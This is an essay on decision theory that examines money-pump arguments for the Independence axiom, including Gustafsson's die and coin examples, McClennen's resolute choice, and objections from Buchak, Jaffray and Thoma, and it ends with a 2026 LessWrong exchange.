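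If the second pump works, the Allais preferences are irrational, and the best-known counterexample to Independence fails. But this would not establish the axiom that expected utility theory needs. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of Independence, and the arguments for the stronger ones need more premises. All of these arguments assume Separability, the Principle of Unexploitability, the limited form of backward induction described above, and a principle that strict preferences survive some small fee. They also assume that the relevant tree is possible, and that preferences that force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation are irrational in every situation.

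| Version of Independence | Condition | Further premises |
|---|---|---|
| Weak strict | Preferring X to Y rules out preferring YpZ to XpZ | None |
| Weak strict, for constant outcomes | Preferring XpU to YpU rules out preferring YpV to XpV | Dominance when every outcome is worse |
| Strong strict | Preferring X to Y requires preferring XpZ to YpZ | Completeness, Transitivity, and dominance when only some outcomes are worse |
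| Biconditional | X is at least as good as Y if and only if XpZ is at least as good as YpZ | The same as for strong strict, and that a souring is always worse |

The die example supports the weak strict version, and the coin example supports the version for constant outcomes, called Independence for Constant Prospects in the 2020 article. The standard derivation of expected utility requires the strong strict version, which also excludes agents who prefer X to Y but are indifferent between the mixtures or cannot compare them.

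Gustafsson uses an invented rule, Cancelling Utility Theory, to show that the difference matters. The rule classifies outcomes as good, neutral or cancelling. To value a prospect, the agent subtracts the probability of a cancelling outcome from the probability of a good one, and counts any negative result as zero. A cancelling outcome therefore offsets an equal chance of a good one but isn't bad in itself.

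An agent who follows this rule can rank all prospects, and its preferences satisfy Transitivity and Continuity. They also satisfy the weak strict version, because mixing two prospects with a third never reverses which one has the larger probability of a good outcome minus probability of a cancelling one. Counting negative results as zero can make two prospects equal but can't reverse their order. The agent prefers a good outcome (value 1) to a neutral one (value 0), but when each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, it is indifferent between the mixtures because both are worth 0. This violates the strong strict version, so the rule is not a form of expected utility theory. The rule also satisfies the version for constant outcomes, so Gustafsson concludes that neither weak version can replace the strong one in the derivation.

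The rule is implausible, as Gustafsson says, but it shows a weaker position that a critic of expected utility could take. An agent could give up the Allais preferences, avoid every reversal, and still not maximize expected utility.

To exclude such agents, Gustafsson turns their indifference into a preference reversal. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $1M to B, a half chance of $3M, but is indifferent between a two-thirds chance of $1M and a one-third chance of $3M. Suppose also that the agent would still prefer a sure $999,000 to B. A two-thirds chance of $999,000 is worse than a two-thirds chance of $1M by dominance, so by Transitivity it is also worse than a one-third chance of $3M, which is the same as a two-thirds chance of B. The agent therefore prefers $999,000 to B, but prefers a two-thirds chance of B to a two-thirds chance of $999,000, so the exploiter can use the die again. A similar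 argument establishes the biconditional version by reducing one of two options between which the agent is indifferent.

These steps require the agent to rank every pair of prospects. In the 2020 article, Gustafsson doubted that arguments of this kind could establish Completeness. The 2022 book offers a separate money pump for it, but adds the premise that an agent should take what it can have now if waiting might lead it to choose a slightly worse version later. Gustafsson describes the argument for Continuity as only "almost a money-pump argument". The case against the Allais preferences is therefore stronger than the case for expected utility as a whole.

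### Fees and dominance

Both pumps require a strict preference to survive some loss, though the loss need not be money. Someone who cares about a car's colour only when choosing between equally cheap cars may seem to be a counterexample, since they prefer red to blue but would not pay a cent for it. But the loss can be a slightly duller red, as long as the buyer cares about that. If the only colours are red and blue, Gustafsson can replace the certain loss with a small chance of loss. The exploiter then gains only sometimes, but still risks nothing. In any case, the objection hardly helps the Allais chooser, since few people who prefer a sure million to L2 would change their minds over $200.

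The die example doesn't use dominance, but the coin example and the stronger versions of Independence rely on it. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, a theory on which an agent, such as the one who squares probabilities, may give extra weight to what happens in the worse cases. Buchak accepts stochastic dominance, which covers both of Gustafsson's dominance premises. Roughly, stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer one prospect to another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. A defender of the Allais preferences who wants to resist the pumps should therefore challenge an assumption other than dominance.

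### One bad case

Gustafsson moves from one costly decision tree to a general verdict on the preferences by assuming that there is no "rational luck": whether an agent's preferences are rational should not depend on whether it meets an exploiter. It therefore doesn't matter that few people will face these offers. On Gustafsson's view, preferences are irrational if they could force an agent to break a requirement of rationality, even if the agent does well with them all its life, so he isn't arguing that they are bad for the agent on balance.

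If this principle is too strict, it counts too many preferences as irrational. Suppose someone can name any finite sum of money and receive it. Whatever sum they name, they could have named a larger one. If passing up a sure gain were always irrational, it would always be irrational to prefer more money to less. Gustafsson's 2020 article suggests restricting the principle to cases with finitely many options. The 2022 book uses exploitation, rather than merely missing a better option, as the sign of irrationality.

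An endless series of offers tests even that standard. Each offer adds to the agent's winnings, but an agent who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a fee. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require an agent with foresight to accept every offer. If it did, the agent would foresee the loss and refuse the first offer. Expected utility maximizers may have to forgo a sure gain in such a case, but they can avoid paying for what they already had.

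### Could the agent have kept it free?

Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan is better whatever happens, but she denies that the better plan is available to a sophisticated chooser. In the die example, the agent would be best off refusing both offers, but before the roll it can't make its later self refuse the swap. On what Buchak calls the time-slice view, an agent is a series of selves, each deciding only for its own moment and treating the others' choices much like other people's. Two people can each make the best choice given what the other will do and still end up with a result that both like less than some alternative. If the selves are in the same position, none of them has acted irrationally.

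Gustafsson grants that paying at the first node is reasonable given the agent's preferences, but he faults the preferences themselves because they prevent the agent from securing the free outcome. He also rejects the comparison between the agent's successive selves and people who fail to cooperate. Those people want different things, whereas the selves in a money pump have identical preferences and each knows what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate.

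But these selves want different things even though their preferences are identical. Before the roll, the agent compares a one-third chance of $3M with a two-thirds chance of $1M, and wants its later self to keep the bet. The later self compares a half chance of $3M with a sure $1M, and wants to swap. Each would make the other's choice if it were in the other's position. The selves of an expected utility maximizer never disagree in this way. That is an advantage of expected utility theory, but someone who holds the time-slice view can still deny that such disagreement is irrational.

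Johanna Thoma makes a related objection, which Gustafsson discusses in the 2022 book. Thoma argues that no single aim supports both parts of the argument. Backward induction makes sense if the agent aims at each moment to get the best prospect still open, while criticizing the final result makes sense if it aims to do well relative to the prospects that were open at the start. Gustafsson asks why a rational agent shouldn't have both aims, since they never conflict for an expected utility maximizer. They do conflict for the agent with the die when the exploiter offers the swap. Gustafsson takes this as evidence against the agent's preferences, but someone defending Thoma can take it as evidence that rationality doesn't require both aims.

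Buchak concedes that someone who accepts her theory can't combine sophisticated choice with the view that norms of rationality apply to the agent over time. She suggests that resolute choice may be the better option if a person's successive selves have a unity that separate people lack. A resolute agent would keep its $100, reach the later node, and turn down the million because that was its plan.

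## McClennen's resolute choice and the case against it

The philosopher Edward McClennen, who coined the term "resolute choice", agrees that an agent should not pay for something it could keep for free, but denies that it must satisfy Independence to avoid doing so. In his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he breaks Hammond's argument into four conditions, shows that together they imply Independence, and rejects one of them.

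### Four conditions and three choosers

Two of the conditions are dynamic consistency and Separability. In Lotito's summary, the other two are roughly these:

- Simple reduction: if a tree has only one choice node, at the start, the agent ranks plans by their prospects.
- Agreement between up-front and step-by-step choice: a plan is acceptable if and only if it would be acceptable in a version of the tree where the agent picks a whole plan at the start and a machine carries it out.

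McClennen argues in *Consequentialist constructions*, the book's chapter on Hammond, that Hammond's consequentialism commits him to simple reduction and the agreement condition. An agent whose preferences violate Independence must give up at least one of McClennen's four conditions, and naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers each give up a different one.

In Gustafsson's die example, the agent can pay $100 to cancel a later offer to trade its bet on $3M for $1M. The example shows what the agent gives up with each choice.

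| Chooser | Condition given up | What it does | Prospect before the roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Dynamic consistency | Plans to refuse both offers, then swaps | Two-thirds chance of $1M |
| Sophisticated | Agreement between up-front and step-by-step choice | Pays to cancel the swap | One-third chance of $3M, less $100 |
| Resolute | Separability | Refuses both offers | One-third chance of $3M |

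The resolute chooser gets the prospect it likes best of the three, while the naive chooser pays nothing but ends up with the one it likes least. The sophisticated chooser would gladly let a machine refuse both offers for it, but it doubts that it would refuse both if it had to decide on them one at a time.

The drawback of resolute choice appears at the later node. Two times in three, the die shows four or lower, and the exploiter offers the agent a sure $1M in exchange for what is now a half chance of $3M. The agent would take the million if it faced this choice in isolation. To keep to its plan, it has to turn the million down, and half the time it will then get nothing.

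### The pragmatic defence

McClennen judges a way of choosing by how well it serves the agent's own preferences. The resolute and sophisticated choosers have the same preferences over gambles, but the resolute one ends up with $100 more whatever the die shows, so it is hard to see why the sophisticated one should count as the rational one.

The comparison with swapping is less one-sided. If the die shows a three or a four, an agent who swaps has a million and a resolute agent has nothing. The case for keeping the bet therefore depends on giving authority to the preference the agent had before the roll. McClennen openly gives it that authority. In a phrase Lotito quotes, the resolute agent treats its first evaluation as "dispositive of evaluation in the future".

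To explain why the later self should follow the plan, McClennen describes resolute choice as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, thinks this should be easier than cooperation between people, because parts of one mind cannot bluff or betray each other. But Jaffray admits that a later self may not care about branches of the decision tree that can no longer be reached, and doubts that every agent could bring itself to follow the plan.

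Jaffray limits how much a later self must sacrifice for the plan. The agent first discards every dominated plan. Each later self may then veto any remaining plan that would leave it worse off, by more than a fixed amount, than the best it could still get. In the die example, the agent discards the plan of paying the $100, because refusing both offers is better however the die lands. Suppose the later self values the half chance of $3M at $900,000. If it will give up $100,000 for the sake of the plan, the agent keeps the bet. If it won't, the agent refuses to pay and later takes the million, which avoids losing the $100 but doesn't give the agent its favourite prospect.

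Experiments on how people choose in such trees have had mixed results. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, studied the same kind of preference reversal as in the die example. They tested four principles of dynamic choice, using real money and a design that did not assume any such principle. Their subjects violated timing independence, roughly the principle that it should not matter whether a chance event comes before or after the choice. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, recorded both what subjects chose and how they valued the decision problems. They classified most subjects as naive or resolute, with slightly more naive, and very few as sophisticated. In Georgalos's (2016) portfolio experiment with unknown probabilities, by contrast, most of the subjects whose choices were sensitive to this ambiguity were sophisticated,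 and only a few were naive or resolute. Such behavioural findings can show that resolute choice is psychologically possible, but not that it is rational.

### What does the agent prefer at the later node?

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice seems plausible only until someone spells out how it works. He finds six versions in the literature, which differ mainly in what the agent wants when the time comes to carry out the plan.

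On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent still prefers the million but turns it down. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice. The descriptions of the outcomes should already include everything the agent cares about, so nothing further can count in favour of the bet. One could answer that the half chance of $3M is better than the one-third chance, less $100, that the agent would have faced without the plan. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason before the roll, but that the alternative to the bet is now the million, which the agent prefers.

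A defender can question whether the agent prefers the million at that point. We know only that it would take the million in a plain choice between the million and the bet. To treat this as its preference in the middle of the tree is to assume Separability. An agent who counts the risk it has already borne, as Machina proposes, prefers the bet there and so does not act against its preference. But McClennen cannot give this answer if, as Lotito puts it, the resolute agent makes a choice that it "disprefers". He then needs another reason why acting against a preference can be rational.

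The Conservative Approach avoids this difficulty by requiring the agent to follow its plan only if it doesn't prefer to deviate. This does not help in the die example, where the later self wants to swap, but it matters for the stronger versions of Independence, which depend on Completeness. Suppose someone cannot compare a career in law with a career in music. They turn down a job in an orchestra, planning to stay in law, and then the orchestra offers the same job at slightly lower pay. If they take it, they end up with a worse version of what they could have had. The Conservative Approach forbids this, and so blocks Gustafsson's money pump for Completeness. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking the second offer, since the better-paid job is no longer available and the person does not prefer law to the worse-paid one. But following the plan isn't irrational either, and it reliably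 prevents the loss, which may be all that a defender of incomplete preferences needs.

Under the Revision Approach, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it no longer wants the million. Gustafsson thinks the critic is then right, because the original preferences look irrational if the agent has to replace them to escape exploitation.

However, the revised preferences need not be those of an expected utility maximizer. In the coin example, the best plan is to refuse every offer, keeping L2 on heads and L3 on tails. An agent who revises its preferences to match this plan must come to prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. These preferences are the reverse of the Allais preferences, and they also violate Independence. The defender can add that the agent revised its preferences in order to carry out the plan it originally ranked highest. This defends the Allais preferences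 as a guide to making plans, but not as a guide to what to do after the toss.

The Constraint Approach goes further, since adopting the plan leaves the agent unable to accept the million. This conflicts with ordinary experience: someone who has resolved to get up at six can still stay in bed. Gustafsson also points out that the tree gives the agent a choice at the later node. If resolving takes that choice away, then resolving is an extra option at the start, and belongs in the tree as one. It might also have a cost, and if the cost is high enough, the agent will not choose it. (He makes the same point about revising one's preferences.)

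Some agents may always be able to bind themselves by an act of will, without giving anything up. A decision tree that omits this ability would then misdescribe their situation. But Gustafsson needs only one possible situation in which the agent lacks the ability or would have to give up too much to use it, because he holds that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force an irrational choice in one possible situation. A defender of resolute choice would have to show that no such situation is possible.

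### Caring about the plan

The remaining versions give the agent a reason to value steadfastness itself. On the Second-Order Approach, the agent still prefers the million, but a second-order preference for keeping to its plans overrides this. Gustafsson replies that anything the agent cares about belongs in its overall preferences. This leads to the Fine-Grained Approach, on which "a million, having broken my plan" is a different outcome from "a million". The agent can then prefer the bet to the first outcome without preferring it to the second.

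Gustafsson considers such a preference irrational because the agent's reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply at the later node, and having once made a decision is not a reason to stick to it. He says the same about an agent who simply hates being money-pumped. After a bad trade, the chance to have kept the original holding for free is a sunk cost. Before the trade, the agent can predict that it won't keep the holding anyway, so it should treat the cost as one that will be sunk. In the die example, an agent who refused to pay only because it hated being exploited would later swap and get a prospect it otherwise likes less than paying.

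One step in this argument works better against cyclic preferences than against violations of Independence. The academic with three contracts plans to turn down every trade and keep the full professorship. At the last node, the alternative is the assistant professorship, which the academic prefers now and already preferred when making the plan. Apart from the plan, the academic has never had a reason to refuse that last trade. Before the roll, however, the agent with the die wanted its later self to keep the bet, so its plan expressed a preference about the choice it now faces. Gustafsson can still say that this preference is no longer relevant, but that would be asserting Separability again.

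He acknowledges that he is substantively limiting what agents may care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. Someone who thinks that attitudes to risk are a matter of taste may wonder why caring about keeping one's resolutions isn't also a matter of taste. The more awkward problem for the defender is that, once outcomes include whether the agent kept its plan, its choices may no longer violate Independence. The Fine-Grained Approach would then show that the behaviour is rational without showing that Independence is mistaken.

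### Thoma's dilemma

The most direct answer to the charge of acting against one's preferences comes from Thoma. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* begins from the idea that instrumental rationality consists in taking the best means to one's ends, whatever they are. Which of an agent's attitudes fix its ends? They might include its attitudes to prospects, or only its attitudes to outcomes. Thoma argues that the case for Separability fails either way. (Thoma applies the term "separability" to preferences, in a sense close to Independence, but the argument also bears on how an agent chooses at a node.)

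In the example, an Allais chooser called Frieda is in the same position as the agent with Raiffa's urn when Q is $0. She plans to take the gamble but knows that she will prefer the sure million when she can choose, so she pays a small fee in advance to bind herself to the gamble.

Suppose first that prospects are among Frieda's ends. Thoma's objection to the money pumps then applies: no single aim supports both the backward induction that leads Frieda to take the million and the criticism of the result. If she cares both about the prospects still open and about those open at the start, her ends conflict. She should then look for a compromise, but the conflict gives her no reason to replace those ends.

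On this view of ends, the critic also cannot use a general principle of dominance to fault Frieda for losing the fee. Someone might value certainty so highly that they choose a sure outcome over a gamble whose every result is better. If their attitude to certainty is one of their ends, the choice is not instrumentally irrational.

Now suppose only outcomes count. Paying the fee is then a failure, since it leaves Frieda with less money whatever happens. But she is also no longer rationally required to follow her preferences between prospects. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies, choosing between 40 cookies and a coin toss for 100. Neither option clearly serves his desire better, so he may rationally choose either. In the same way, Frieda's desire for money does not settle whether she should take the million or the gamble. She can take the gamble despite preferring the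 million, as McClennen recommends, or she can refuse to pay the fee and take the million later. Both options avoid the sure loss without requiring her to change her preferences.

If Thoma is right, the Counter-Preferential Approach survives Gustafsson's objection. He treats an all-things-considered preference between prospects as binding at the moment of choice, but it isn't binding if the agent's only ends are outcomes. On this view Frieda is allowed to have the Allais preferences, but she has little reason to be guided by them. If she may set aside her preference for the million whenever her desire for money doesn't settle the choice, she may presumably set aside her preference for L4 over L3 as well.

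This defence also covers less than McClennen wants. His resolute chooser could try the addictive drug and then stop as planned, despite the new craving. But the later preference in that case is about outcomes, and Thoma regards acting against such a preference as instrumentally irrational.

### An exchange on LessWrong

Many of the same arguments came up in the 2026 discussion of the essay *On The Independence Axiom*. Its main argument, which is close to McClennen's, is that dynamic consistency prevents exploitation, so resolute and sophisticated choosers should both be safe. Elliott Thornley objected that sophisticated choosers can still be money-pumped on the usual definition. The author accepted this in a footnote and now claims immunity only for resolute choosers.

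Thornley also raised Gustafsson's objections, which he summarized as a choice between acting against one's preferences and changing them. The author answered with an agent from ergodicity economics, a research programme that evaluates gambles by how fast wealth grows over time. At every node, this agent wants the highest growth rate over its whole trajectory, so it neither acts against its preference nor revises it. The essay also draws a parallel with updateless decision theory, developed partly on the same forum, in which an agent chooses a policy for all possible observations and still cares about the possibilities that its observations rule out.

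Some commenters doubted that the growth-maximizing agent violates Independence. One argued that it would choose like an expected utility maximizer whose utility is the logarithm of final wealth. The author denied this, because his agent is neutral towards risk when gains add up instead of compounding. Another commenter pointed out that sticking to a plan doesn't show a violation, since expected utility maximizers do that too. To show that an agent rejects Separability, one needs a case like the die example, where the agent follows its plan even though a fresh look at the remaining options would favour a different move. An agent who cares only about its whole trajectory can say there that it never preferred the million, but it then has to explain why a roll of five or six, which did not happen, should still count against taking the million.
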